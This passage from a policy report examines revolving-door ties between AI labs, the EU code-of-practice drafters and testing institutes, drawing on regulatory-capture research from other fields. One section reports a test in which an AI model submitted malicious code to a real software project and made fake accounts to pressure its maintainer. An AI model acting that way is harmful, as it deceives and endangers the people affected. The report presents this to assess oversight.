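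The figure of nine depends on how some positions are classified. It would fall to seven if Schaake's seat in the European Parliament and Oliver's place on the Spanish board counted as government work. Counting Ziosi's policy centre at Oxford as a think tank would also lower it. Oliver's biography also mentions a career partly in industry but names no companies.

Four people had lab, think tank or foreign government experience, and all four were among the nine members of the three groups on systemic risk. None of the four people on transparency and copyright had such a background. Three of those with this experience had worked for a foreign government, in each case the British one, and two of the three had helped to build its testing institute. The code's safety and security chapter, which covers systemic risk, applies only to companies with the most advanced models, so this experience was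 concentrated in the part of the code that matters most to AI labs.

Members of the risk mitigation group also had earlier ties to one another. Rajkumar had been a researcher at Mila, the institute Bengio founded, and Privitera was lead writer of the international report that Bengio chaired. Bengio and Anderljung, who were in different groups, had already co-authored three of the five well-known policy papers from 2020 to 2025. But the drafters' outlooks varied. Two specialised in copyright law, and Schaake had written *The Tech Coup*, a book about the excessive power of technology companies.

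Eight of the thirteen worked for institutions outside the EU, and the Commission listed three as American or Canadian. The citizenship rule for contract agents did not apply to these unpaid roles, so the AI Office could bring in experts it would have struggled to hire.

### Where the drafters went next

Rajkumar announced on 5 August 2024 that he had left the British civil service, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). He was a vice-chair in Brussels eight weeks later.

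He had reportedly joined Anthropic by November 2025, about four months after the code came out. His profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, confirms his roles at the UK institute and in the code but doesn't mention Anthropic. It still describes him as leading the drafting, so it may be out of date.

If the report is right, he moved to a company that signed the code he had helped write. A drafter would know what the ambiguous passages were meant to achieve. A company could use that knowledge to comply properly or to find the weakest reading a regulator would accept. Nothing published suggests that he had the job in mind during the drafting.

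Bengio and Anderljung still hold the posts they held then. There seems to be no public record of where the other ten have worked since, so it isn't possible to say how often drafters moved to industry.

### How the office chose them

Academics and other independent experts could volunteer, and the AI Office chose among them. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set three criteria: expertise, the ability to run a complicated drafting process, and independence, meaning no financial or other interest that might affect a candidate's impartiality. The Commission later said it had also considered geography and gender.

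Applicants had to declare any direct or indirect interests related to the code. The office said that it "might" publish the successful candidates' declarations and CVs, but its announcement of the thirteen contained only short biographies. In its call, the office didn't specify whether indirect interests included those of an employer's donors. That question arises for Anderljung, because GovAI receives money from Coefficient Giving, whose main donor invested in Anthropic. The call also placed no limits on where chairs could work afterwards.

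The chairs' work was unpaid and needed time every week for about eight months, with some intensive periods. The lack of pay removed one possible source of dependence on the Commission, but it also favoured people whose university or think tank would keep paying them while they worked on the code.

### Did the labs have better access?

Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening session in September 2024. They could take part in working group meetings and send written comments on each draft. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that companies that made general-purpose models were also invited to separate workshops with the chairs because the code was mainly addressed to them.

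Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German campaign group LobbyControl, argues that the workshops gave those companies an unfair advantage. Fifteen American firms, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. About 350 other organisations could not attend. In the general meetings, participants could submit questions and vote on them through an online tool, but could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant says the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

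The AI Office had promised to share minutes of the company workshops with everyone, but participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received them. Minutes would have let the other organisations see what the companies had asked for and reply.

Google made the opposite complaint to the Commission, saying that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Both complaints can be true, because Google was right about the number of organisations taking part, while the campaigners were describing how much time each side had with the drafters.

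Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's plan, which gave model makers workshops "in addition to" the general meetings. A better defence would have been that these companies needed extra access because they would have to carry out the code's measures.

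The most specific evidence of influence concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue for removing large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of systemic risks that companies must assess. The third draft moved it to a list of optional risks. This shows that the companies coordinated and that the draft changed in the direction they wanted, but not that their request caused the change. Corporate Europe Observatory published its findings before the final version of the code appeared.

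Companies also had power because signing the code was voluntary, and Meta had threatened not to sign. If the largest developers had all refused, the code would have achieved little. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and lists xAI as having signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list. The AI Office now also chairs a taskforce where signatories discuss how to apply the code.

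### The consultants behind the process

Corporate Europe Observatory saw possible conflicts of interest among the contractors that supported the AI Office, though it didn't accuse any of the thirteen drafters of having one. The Commission had hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award during the drafting. Accenture, which works with several model makers, had bought Intellera in April 2024. Google, Meta and Microsoft were among the paying corporate members of CEPS.

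Insiders said the contractors prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summarising can affect the result, because chairs with hundreds of submissions to read may rely on the summaries. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be a political problem.

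The two groups planned to take the matter in June 2025 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Their complaint concerned Wavestone and Intellera, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025). No outcome appears to be public.

### The scientific panel

A panel of 60 independent experts now supports the AI Office's supervision of general-purpose models. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape* reports that members serve two-year terms that began in June 2026. Under the AI Act, the panel can formally alert the office when it suspects a model poses a systemic risk, which gives it more influence than an ordinary advisory group.

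The Act requires members to be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, and to declare their interests publicly. This is stricter than the rule for the code's drafters, whose declarations the office could keep private. However, the Act does not exclude former lab employees, and there seems to be no published count of members by previous employer.

### Rules on joining and leaving

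The EU's Staff Regulations require the Commission to check candidates for conflicts of interest before it hires them. Staff may not handle matters in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence, or hold a stake in a company the Commission oversees if the stake could do the same. A recruit with valuable shares in a lab might therefore have to sell them, as Ian Hogarth did in Britain.

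Outside advisers come under separate rules. The Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, who is not on the AI Office's staff, as its special envoy for industrial AI while he chaired the supervisory board of Siemens and sat on the boards of an energy company that supplies data centres and an investment fund with technology holdings. Four campaign groups objected, and the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2026, according to *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026). The Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) covers the case.

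Former staff must tell the Commission about any new job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their last three years of work there and could conflict with the Commission's interests, the Commission can attach conditions or forbid it. Senior officials also face a one-year ban, in principle, on lobbying former colleagues about matters they handled. These rules are stronger than the American ones because the Commission can forbid a job.

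The Commission can approve a move even to a closely related job, as it did in one case outside the AI Office. A manager with more than 20 years in the competition department joined a multinational company in July 2024 to run its competition and regulatory work. The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in how the Commission had handled the risks.

The leaving rules also apply to contract agents, so a specialist who leaves the AI Office after a one-year contract could face restrictions for two years. Strict enforcement would help protect the labs' secrets but make it harder to attract their staff, the same trade-off as at the UK institute. The Commission has not had to make that choice in any publicly known case, since the only departures from the AI Office that Transformer identified were to the UK institute.

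## Does a shared career background change what a public body does?

British, American and European rules on job moves are based on the assumption that an official's past or future employer can affect official decisions. Researchers have tested this assumption for patents, banking and securities fraud, with mixed results. No published study appears to have tested it for AI, so the best evidence comes from other fields.

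### How a career could affect decisions

At least five mechanisms are possible, and each predicts something different.

| Mechanism | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Hope of a job | Officials go easier on companies that might hire them, most of all when those companies are hiring |
| Display of skill | Officials who later join industry were tougher than colleagues who stayed |
| Inside knowledge | Officials who came from industry find more problems than their colleagues do |
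| Privileged access | Companies that hire former officials get more meetings or better treatment afterwards |
| Cultural capture | Officials who came from industry overlook what the industry overlooks, even with nothing to gain |

The hope of a company job can influence an official without any deal. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. An official who wants a job only has to notice whom companies have hired before and how those people behaved in office. The absence of a secret deal is therefore weak evidence that an official is impartial.

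The clearest evidence of privileged access comes from lobbying. *From Prosecutor to Partner* (Miller and Curry, 2026) cites a study of former congressional staff who became lobbyists. The revenue they brought in fell by 24% when the politician they had worked for left office. Their knowledge of Congress had not changed, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. Share prices are harder to interpret. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that a financial firm's shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry when it announced that it had hired a former regulator. Investors might have been welcoming the person's expertise, contacts or both.

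The legal scholar James Kwak described cultural capture among American financial regulators before the 2008 crisis. In his account, officials are more open to arguments from people they see as members of their own group, people of high status and people they know. Cultural capture is the hardest mechanism to detect, because the officials believe they are serving the public.

### Securities lawyers

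The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, often loses lawyers to firms that defend companies against it. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 196 were still at the SEC, 103 had joined private law firms and 37 had gone elsewhere.

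The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally. In cases with damages, lawyers who later joined law firms had won larger damages than their colleagues, but they did not differ on the other two measures.

The contrast was sharper for lawyers who went to firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Moving from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile on this specialisation was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. This fits the idea that lawyers enforce harder to display their skill, since a firm that fights the SEC wants people who know how to win. But on some measures, enforcement was weaker among lawyers in Washington who later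 joined specialist firms, and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

The study covers only cases that the SEC had already filed. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could have dropped an investigation before that point, and the SEC doesn't release data on targets it never charged. deHaan and colleagues tried to address this by examining cases with heavy press coverage, which would have been hard to drop, and found no difference there. Michael Smallberg, of the Project On Government Oversight, still thought the early stage mattered. He told The New York Times, in *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation.

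### Patent examiners

US patent examiners have unusual freedom for junior staff, because they decide whether to grant a patent and a supervisor's approval is mostly a formality. Many leave after a few years for better-paid work at law firms that file patent applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

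Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. An examiner who usually grants 60 of every 100 applications would grant 68 to 71 of a future employer's. Examiners also granted 6.2 to 11% more patents to other firms in their future employer's ZIP code. This suggests they were trying to please several possible employers, since people who want to live in a certain place may apply to more than one firm there.

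The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Patents granted to an examiner's future employer received 21 to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common measure of quality. If the firms had been submitting better applications, their patents should have received more citations.

### Bank regulators

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) studies personnel flows instead of individual decisions. It uses about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators, and compares their career moves with the number of severe enforcement actions in each state and year.

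When enforcement was intense, more people left bank regulators for the private sector, and even more joined the regulators. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, fewer should have left at such times. Lucca and colleagues think the pattern fits what they call "regulatory schooling", in which people learn complicated rules in government and then sell that knowledge to industry. If so, the danger is that regulators will make rules too complicated, because complexity raises the value of what they know.

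The authors call this evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent". It can't show whether the people who left had been strict or lenient. A bank in trouble with its regulator needs staff who understand the rules, so it might hire former regulators regardless of how strict they had been.

The CVs also show that regulators struggle to keep good staff. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, but only 64% of those who started two decades later did. People with more education left sooner.

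### Why the results differ

Employers in these fields want different things. A law firm that defends clients in court gains from hiring a strong opponent, so an SEC lawyer can impress it by winning cases. A patent firm mainly wants its applications to succeed, so it dislikes an examiner's rejections even when they are well founded. The SEC lawyer's toughness is also on public record, while few people will notice one generous patent decision among thousands.

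That explanation doesn't seem to cover prosecutors, who also work in public against large law firms. Miller and Curry studied US federal prosecutors in criminal cases against companies and found that those who later went into private practice had been more lenient towards companies than those who stayed in government, most clearly in cases involving big law firms. They suggest that a reputation for being reasonable may help a prosecutor more than one for aggression. The exceptions in the SEC study, especially for firms with many SEC alumni, fit this pattern.

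The studies also measure different stages of the process. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) used payroll data on 22 million federal employees and the salary threshold above which American officials face a cooling-off period. It found that suspiciously many employees earned just less than the threshold, as if they were protecting their chance of an industry job. According to *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024), the same research found that SEC lawyers filed more enforcement actions once stricter restrictions applied to them. SEC lawyers may therefore be slow to start cases against possible employers but still fight hard in the cases they do start, and a study of filed cases would detect only the second effect.

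A third reason is selection. People who leave government may differ in ability, ambition or sympathy for business from those who stay, and those traits could affect their decisions in office even if they never thought about their next job.

| Study | What it compares | Main result | Does it rule out simple selection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| deHaan and colleagues | SEC lawyers who left and who stayed | Leavers tougher, especially those bound for specialist firms | Partly |
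| Tabakovic and Wollmann | The same examiner's decisions about different firms | Leniency towards future and possible employers | Largely |
| Lucca and colleagues | States and years with more or less enforcement | More departures when enforcement is intense | No |
| Miller and Curry | Prosecutors who left and who stayed | Leavers more lenient towards companies | No |

deHaan and colleagues controlled for a lawyer's education and experience and for the likelihood of leaving. They also argue that if ability explained the results, it should have shown up among all the best lawyers who left, whichever kind of firm they joined. But specialist firms may be better than others at spotting the SEC's best litigators. In that case the lawyers were tough because they were good, and the prospect of a job changed nothing.

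The patent study has the strongest design because it compares decisions made by the same examiner, so an examiner who is generous to everyone won't affect the result. The patent office also allocates applications almost at random within each technical unit, so examiners can't easily choose the good ones. Two further tests make it less likely that examiners already liked a firm and later joined it for that reason. The leniency was strongest in years when firms were hiring, which has little to do with an examiner's personal tastes. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed did not.

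A well-designed study can show that officials do favours without showing that a ban on job moves would help. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that cooling-off periods could deter talented people from joining, and that the hope of a good job may make examiners work harder. They also mention research on credit rating analysts. One study found that analysts gave slightly higher ratings to companies they later joined, but another found that such analysts were more accurate overall.

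### Officials who came from industry

Most of this research is about the jobs officials take next. For staff at the UK AI Security Institute, previous employers are easier to study because their next jobs are mostly unknown.

On average, officials from industry don't seem to be lenient. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and other SEC lawyers, though this part of the study was small. In Duchin and Wang's study of the heads of 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022, agencies issued 53% more enforcement actions a year under leaders who had worked in the private sector, and total penalties were almost six times as high.

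There are several reasons to be cautious about those figures. The paper describes its sample both as roughly 500 people and as 1,338. Private-sector experience can mean work at any company, not just one in the industry the agency oversees. A few very large penalties could account for much of the monetary difference. Presidents may also choose business leaders to head agencies they want to be active.

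One study found a more specific bias involving officials' former employers. Kubic, Silva and Toynbee studied SEC staff who check companies' financial statements, as one of them explains in McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*. Reviewers who had worked for an accounting firm, such as Deloitte, were less likely to detect errors in accounts that firm had audited.

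These reviewers had no financial interest in the result and no continuing relationship with the firm. They may have trusted their old colleagues, or learned the same habits and therefore had the same blind spots. Either explanation would be close to cultural capture. The bias faded as reviewers gained several years of government experience.

A public body's average record could hide a bias toward a former employer. If a former OpenAI researcher were strict with every other lab but missed faults in OpenAI's models, the researcher's overall record might look excellent. Short postings would make this bias a bigger problem, because someone who stays for only a year or two may leave before it fades.

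### Should every agency have the same rules?

If the effects vary this much, uniform restrictions may be a mistake. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo argue in *Leave the Door Open?* (2026) that American rules should depend on which agency a person leaves and where they go. Current law sets cooling-off periods for the executive branch by seniority and does not distinguish, for example, a financial regulator from an environmental one.

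Among 6,430 directors and senior executives at S&P 500 companies, 495 (7.7%) had worked in the public sector. Only 128 of the 495 had joined a company in a sector they had worked on as officials, the move that usually worries critics most. The military accounted for 16.8% of the former officials and the Federal Reserve for 13.1%, while the environmental and aviation regulators supplied few or none.

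The average gap between leaving government and starting the current job was 2.8 years for people from Congress and 11.4 years for people from the SEC. This overstates how long some of them stayed away from industry, because the gap runs until they started their current job, even if they held other private-sector jobs first. Someone who left the SEC for a law firm and joined a company board ten years later would be recorded as having a ten-year gap.

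Eckstein and colleagues want stricter rules where moves are most common or most worrying, and looser ones elsewhere. But common moves aren't necessarily harmful, and they accept that it is too early for firm conclusions about which sectors are harmed. They propose that agencies collect data on where former staff go, which would help settle that question.

Applied to AI, their approach could require evaluators to wait a long time before joining a lab whose unreleased models they have tested, while letting them join a university immediately. That would protect confidential information without discouraging everyone who might want to work for a testing institute, but it would not change the habits of thought that people bring with them.

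### What experts believe about AI policy

The best-known study of capture in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), records opinions rather than decisions. In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly in the United States. None of the experts then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The researchers showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

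| Form of influence | Interviews that mentioned it as important |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Controlling information about AI systems | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

The revolving door came up in six interviews at most. Some experts thought it was not yet a major issue, while others expected it to grow once there were rules to enforce. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, because most credible experts had ties to industry or wanted them.

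One interviewee gave a possible example of privileged access. A top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer joined Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The hire may have helped Microsoft gain access, but it was an obvious company to invite anyway.

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about rules that would shut out smaller competitors, a concern that came up in only three interviews. Their views on cultural capture were mixed. Several thought that politicians deferred to technology executives because of their status, and one described how companies dismissed outside experts as out of date. But nobody suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak found that financial regulators identified with the finance industry.

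A former congressional staff member said that extra technical expertise makes an office less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. Such a change is hard to interpret because the experts may have talked the office out of a bad idea or passed on industry's view of what is reasonable.

The interviews can't show that influence changed any decision, and Wei and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that it has. The sample was small and wasn't random. The study also came from inside the network it examines. Wei was a fellow at RAND, gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the work, and the acknowledgements thank Markus Anderljung of GovAI. Those ties don't make the findings wrong, and they may have made it easier to arrange frank interviews.

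Newer work is more critical of the companies. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes their influence as a growing threat to the rule of law and refers to "government complicity". *Brainrot* (2026) argues that deskilling and addiction are overlooked risks of AI, and that the power of technology companies affects how everyone understands AI safety. Neither work compares the decisions of officials with different career backgrounds.

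### An unfavourable report about an Anthropic model

One recent case bears on whether ties to labs make a testing institute lenient. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

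The institute published this even though former lab staff hold senior scientific posts there and Anthropic had just hired one of the institute's former advisers. A body that wanted to please Anthropic would have had good reason not to publish it, so the case counts against simple leniency.

But this is only one case, and the institute had its own reasons to publish. The incident happened during its own test, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so silence could have looked like a cover-up. Anthropic also published an assessment, which called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Publication is also consistent with staff displaying their skill to future employers, because labs want to hire people who can find failures like this one.

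Cultural capture would affect which risks the institute studies. The case doesn't test this, because an AI system that deceives people and attacks real targets is a central concern of safety researchers, including those at Anthropic. A better test would be whether former lab staff give less attention to harms their old colleagues rarely discuss, such as discrimination or the effect of AI on workers' bargaining power.

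A public body's narrow agenda doesn't prove that its staff brought it with them, because ministers may have set it. When the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute in 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers made that choice, and a team with no lab experience would have had to follow it.

### Do close ties help or harm oversight?

One argument for close ties is that someone who has trained advanced models is more likely to notice when a test was too easy, a company has left something out or a safeguard won't work in practice. Testing institutes can't compel labs to cooperate, so evaluators the labs trust may also get earlier and fuller access. The evidence from securities enforcement suggests that people with industry careers can be at least as tough as their colleagues.

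Critics can reply that testing institutes lack the SEC's legal powers and its opportunities to win public victories. An evaluator who depends on a lab's goodwill for access has a reason to avoid offending it. Restrictions may also drive away less talent than feared. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, which summarizes research by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, reports that tighter restrictions would reduce the supply of federal staff by only 0.14%. The effect could be much larger for AI specialists, given what labs pay.

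The argument against close ties doesn't depend on corruption, or even leniency. Policymakers who know they lack expertise ask for outside help, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant technology companies supplying it have interests of their own. If the officials receiving that help were trained at the same companies, nobody may question the assumptions both sides share. The best evidence for this is the SEC reviewers who missed errors at their old firms' clients. The distance between AI safety and AI ethics researchers could add to the problem.

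Defenders of close ties can answer that the shared priorities may be right. If people who have worked with advanced models worry most about cyberattacks and loss of control, that could be because they understand the models. Some former lab staff, like Geoffrey Irving, also join public bodies with reservations about the companies. Staff from consumer protection or civil rights would have blind spots too, and might miss dangers that take technical knowledge to see.

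On present evidence, shared blind spots are a stronger argument than leniency against close ties between testing institutes and AI labs. The best evidence of leniency comes from patent examiners, who can do a possible employer a favour that almost nobody will notice. Several people usually work on a major model evaluation, which makes such favours harder to hide, but teamwork protects less well against blind spots if everyone on the team shares them.

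### A study that could decide

A testing institute could check its evaluators for bias by giving them all the same reports on models from several labs and asking them to score how serious the problems were from 0 to 100. Because the reports would be the same, the check would work even if one lab's models really were safer.

Suppose evaluators score models on a scale where lower is more favourable. Former staff of lab A give its models an average of 50 and lab B's models 60, while other evaluators give them 58 and 61. The gap is ten points among former staff and three among the others, so former staff are seven points more lenient towards their old employer than expected from the other evaluators' scores.

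Hiding the labs' names from half the evaluators would help explain such a result. If the gap disappeared, loyalty or hope of a job would be the likely cause. If it remained, it would probably be because the former staff had learned to see certain problems as normal. Some evaluators might recognise a model from its style, so researchers should also ask them to guess which lab made it.

A small organisation may have too few evaluators for such a study. With 12 former staff of one lab and 12 other evaluators, each scoring 20 reports per lab, a study could reliably detect a difference of about eight points or more if individual scores typically varied by 20 points. With five people in each group, the difference would have to be at least about 13 points. The British and American institutes might therefore have to pool their staff.

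Scores on finished reports can't show which problems nobody looked for. Researchers could test for such gaps by planting known faults in experimental models and giving separate teams the same time to find them. The results below are invented.

| Type of fault (ten of each) | Found by former lab staff | Found by evaluators from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at cyberattacks | 9 | 4 |
| Hiding mistakes from the user | 8 | 5 |
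| Discrimination in job screening | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 17 |

In this example, the former lab staff are better evaluators overall but miss most of the discrimination. Both explanations would be partly right, and a mixed team would probably do better than either group alone. If the former lab staff found more faults of every type, the case for hiring from labs would be much stronger. The teams would have to choose what to look for, because giving them a list of the planted faults would hide the blind spots the study was meant to find.
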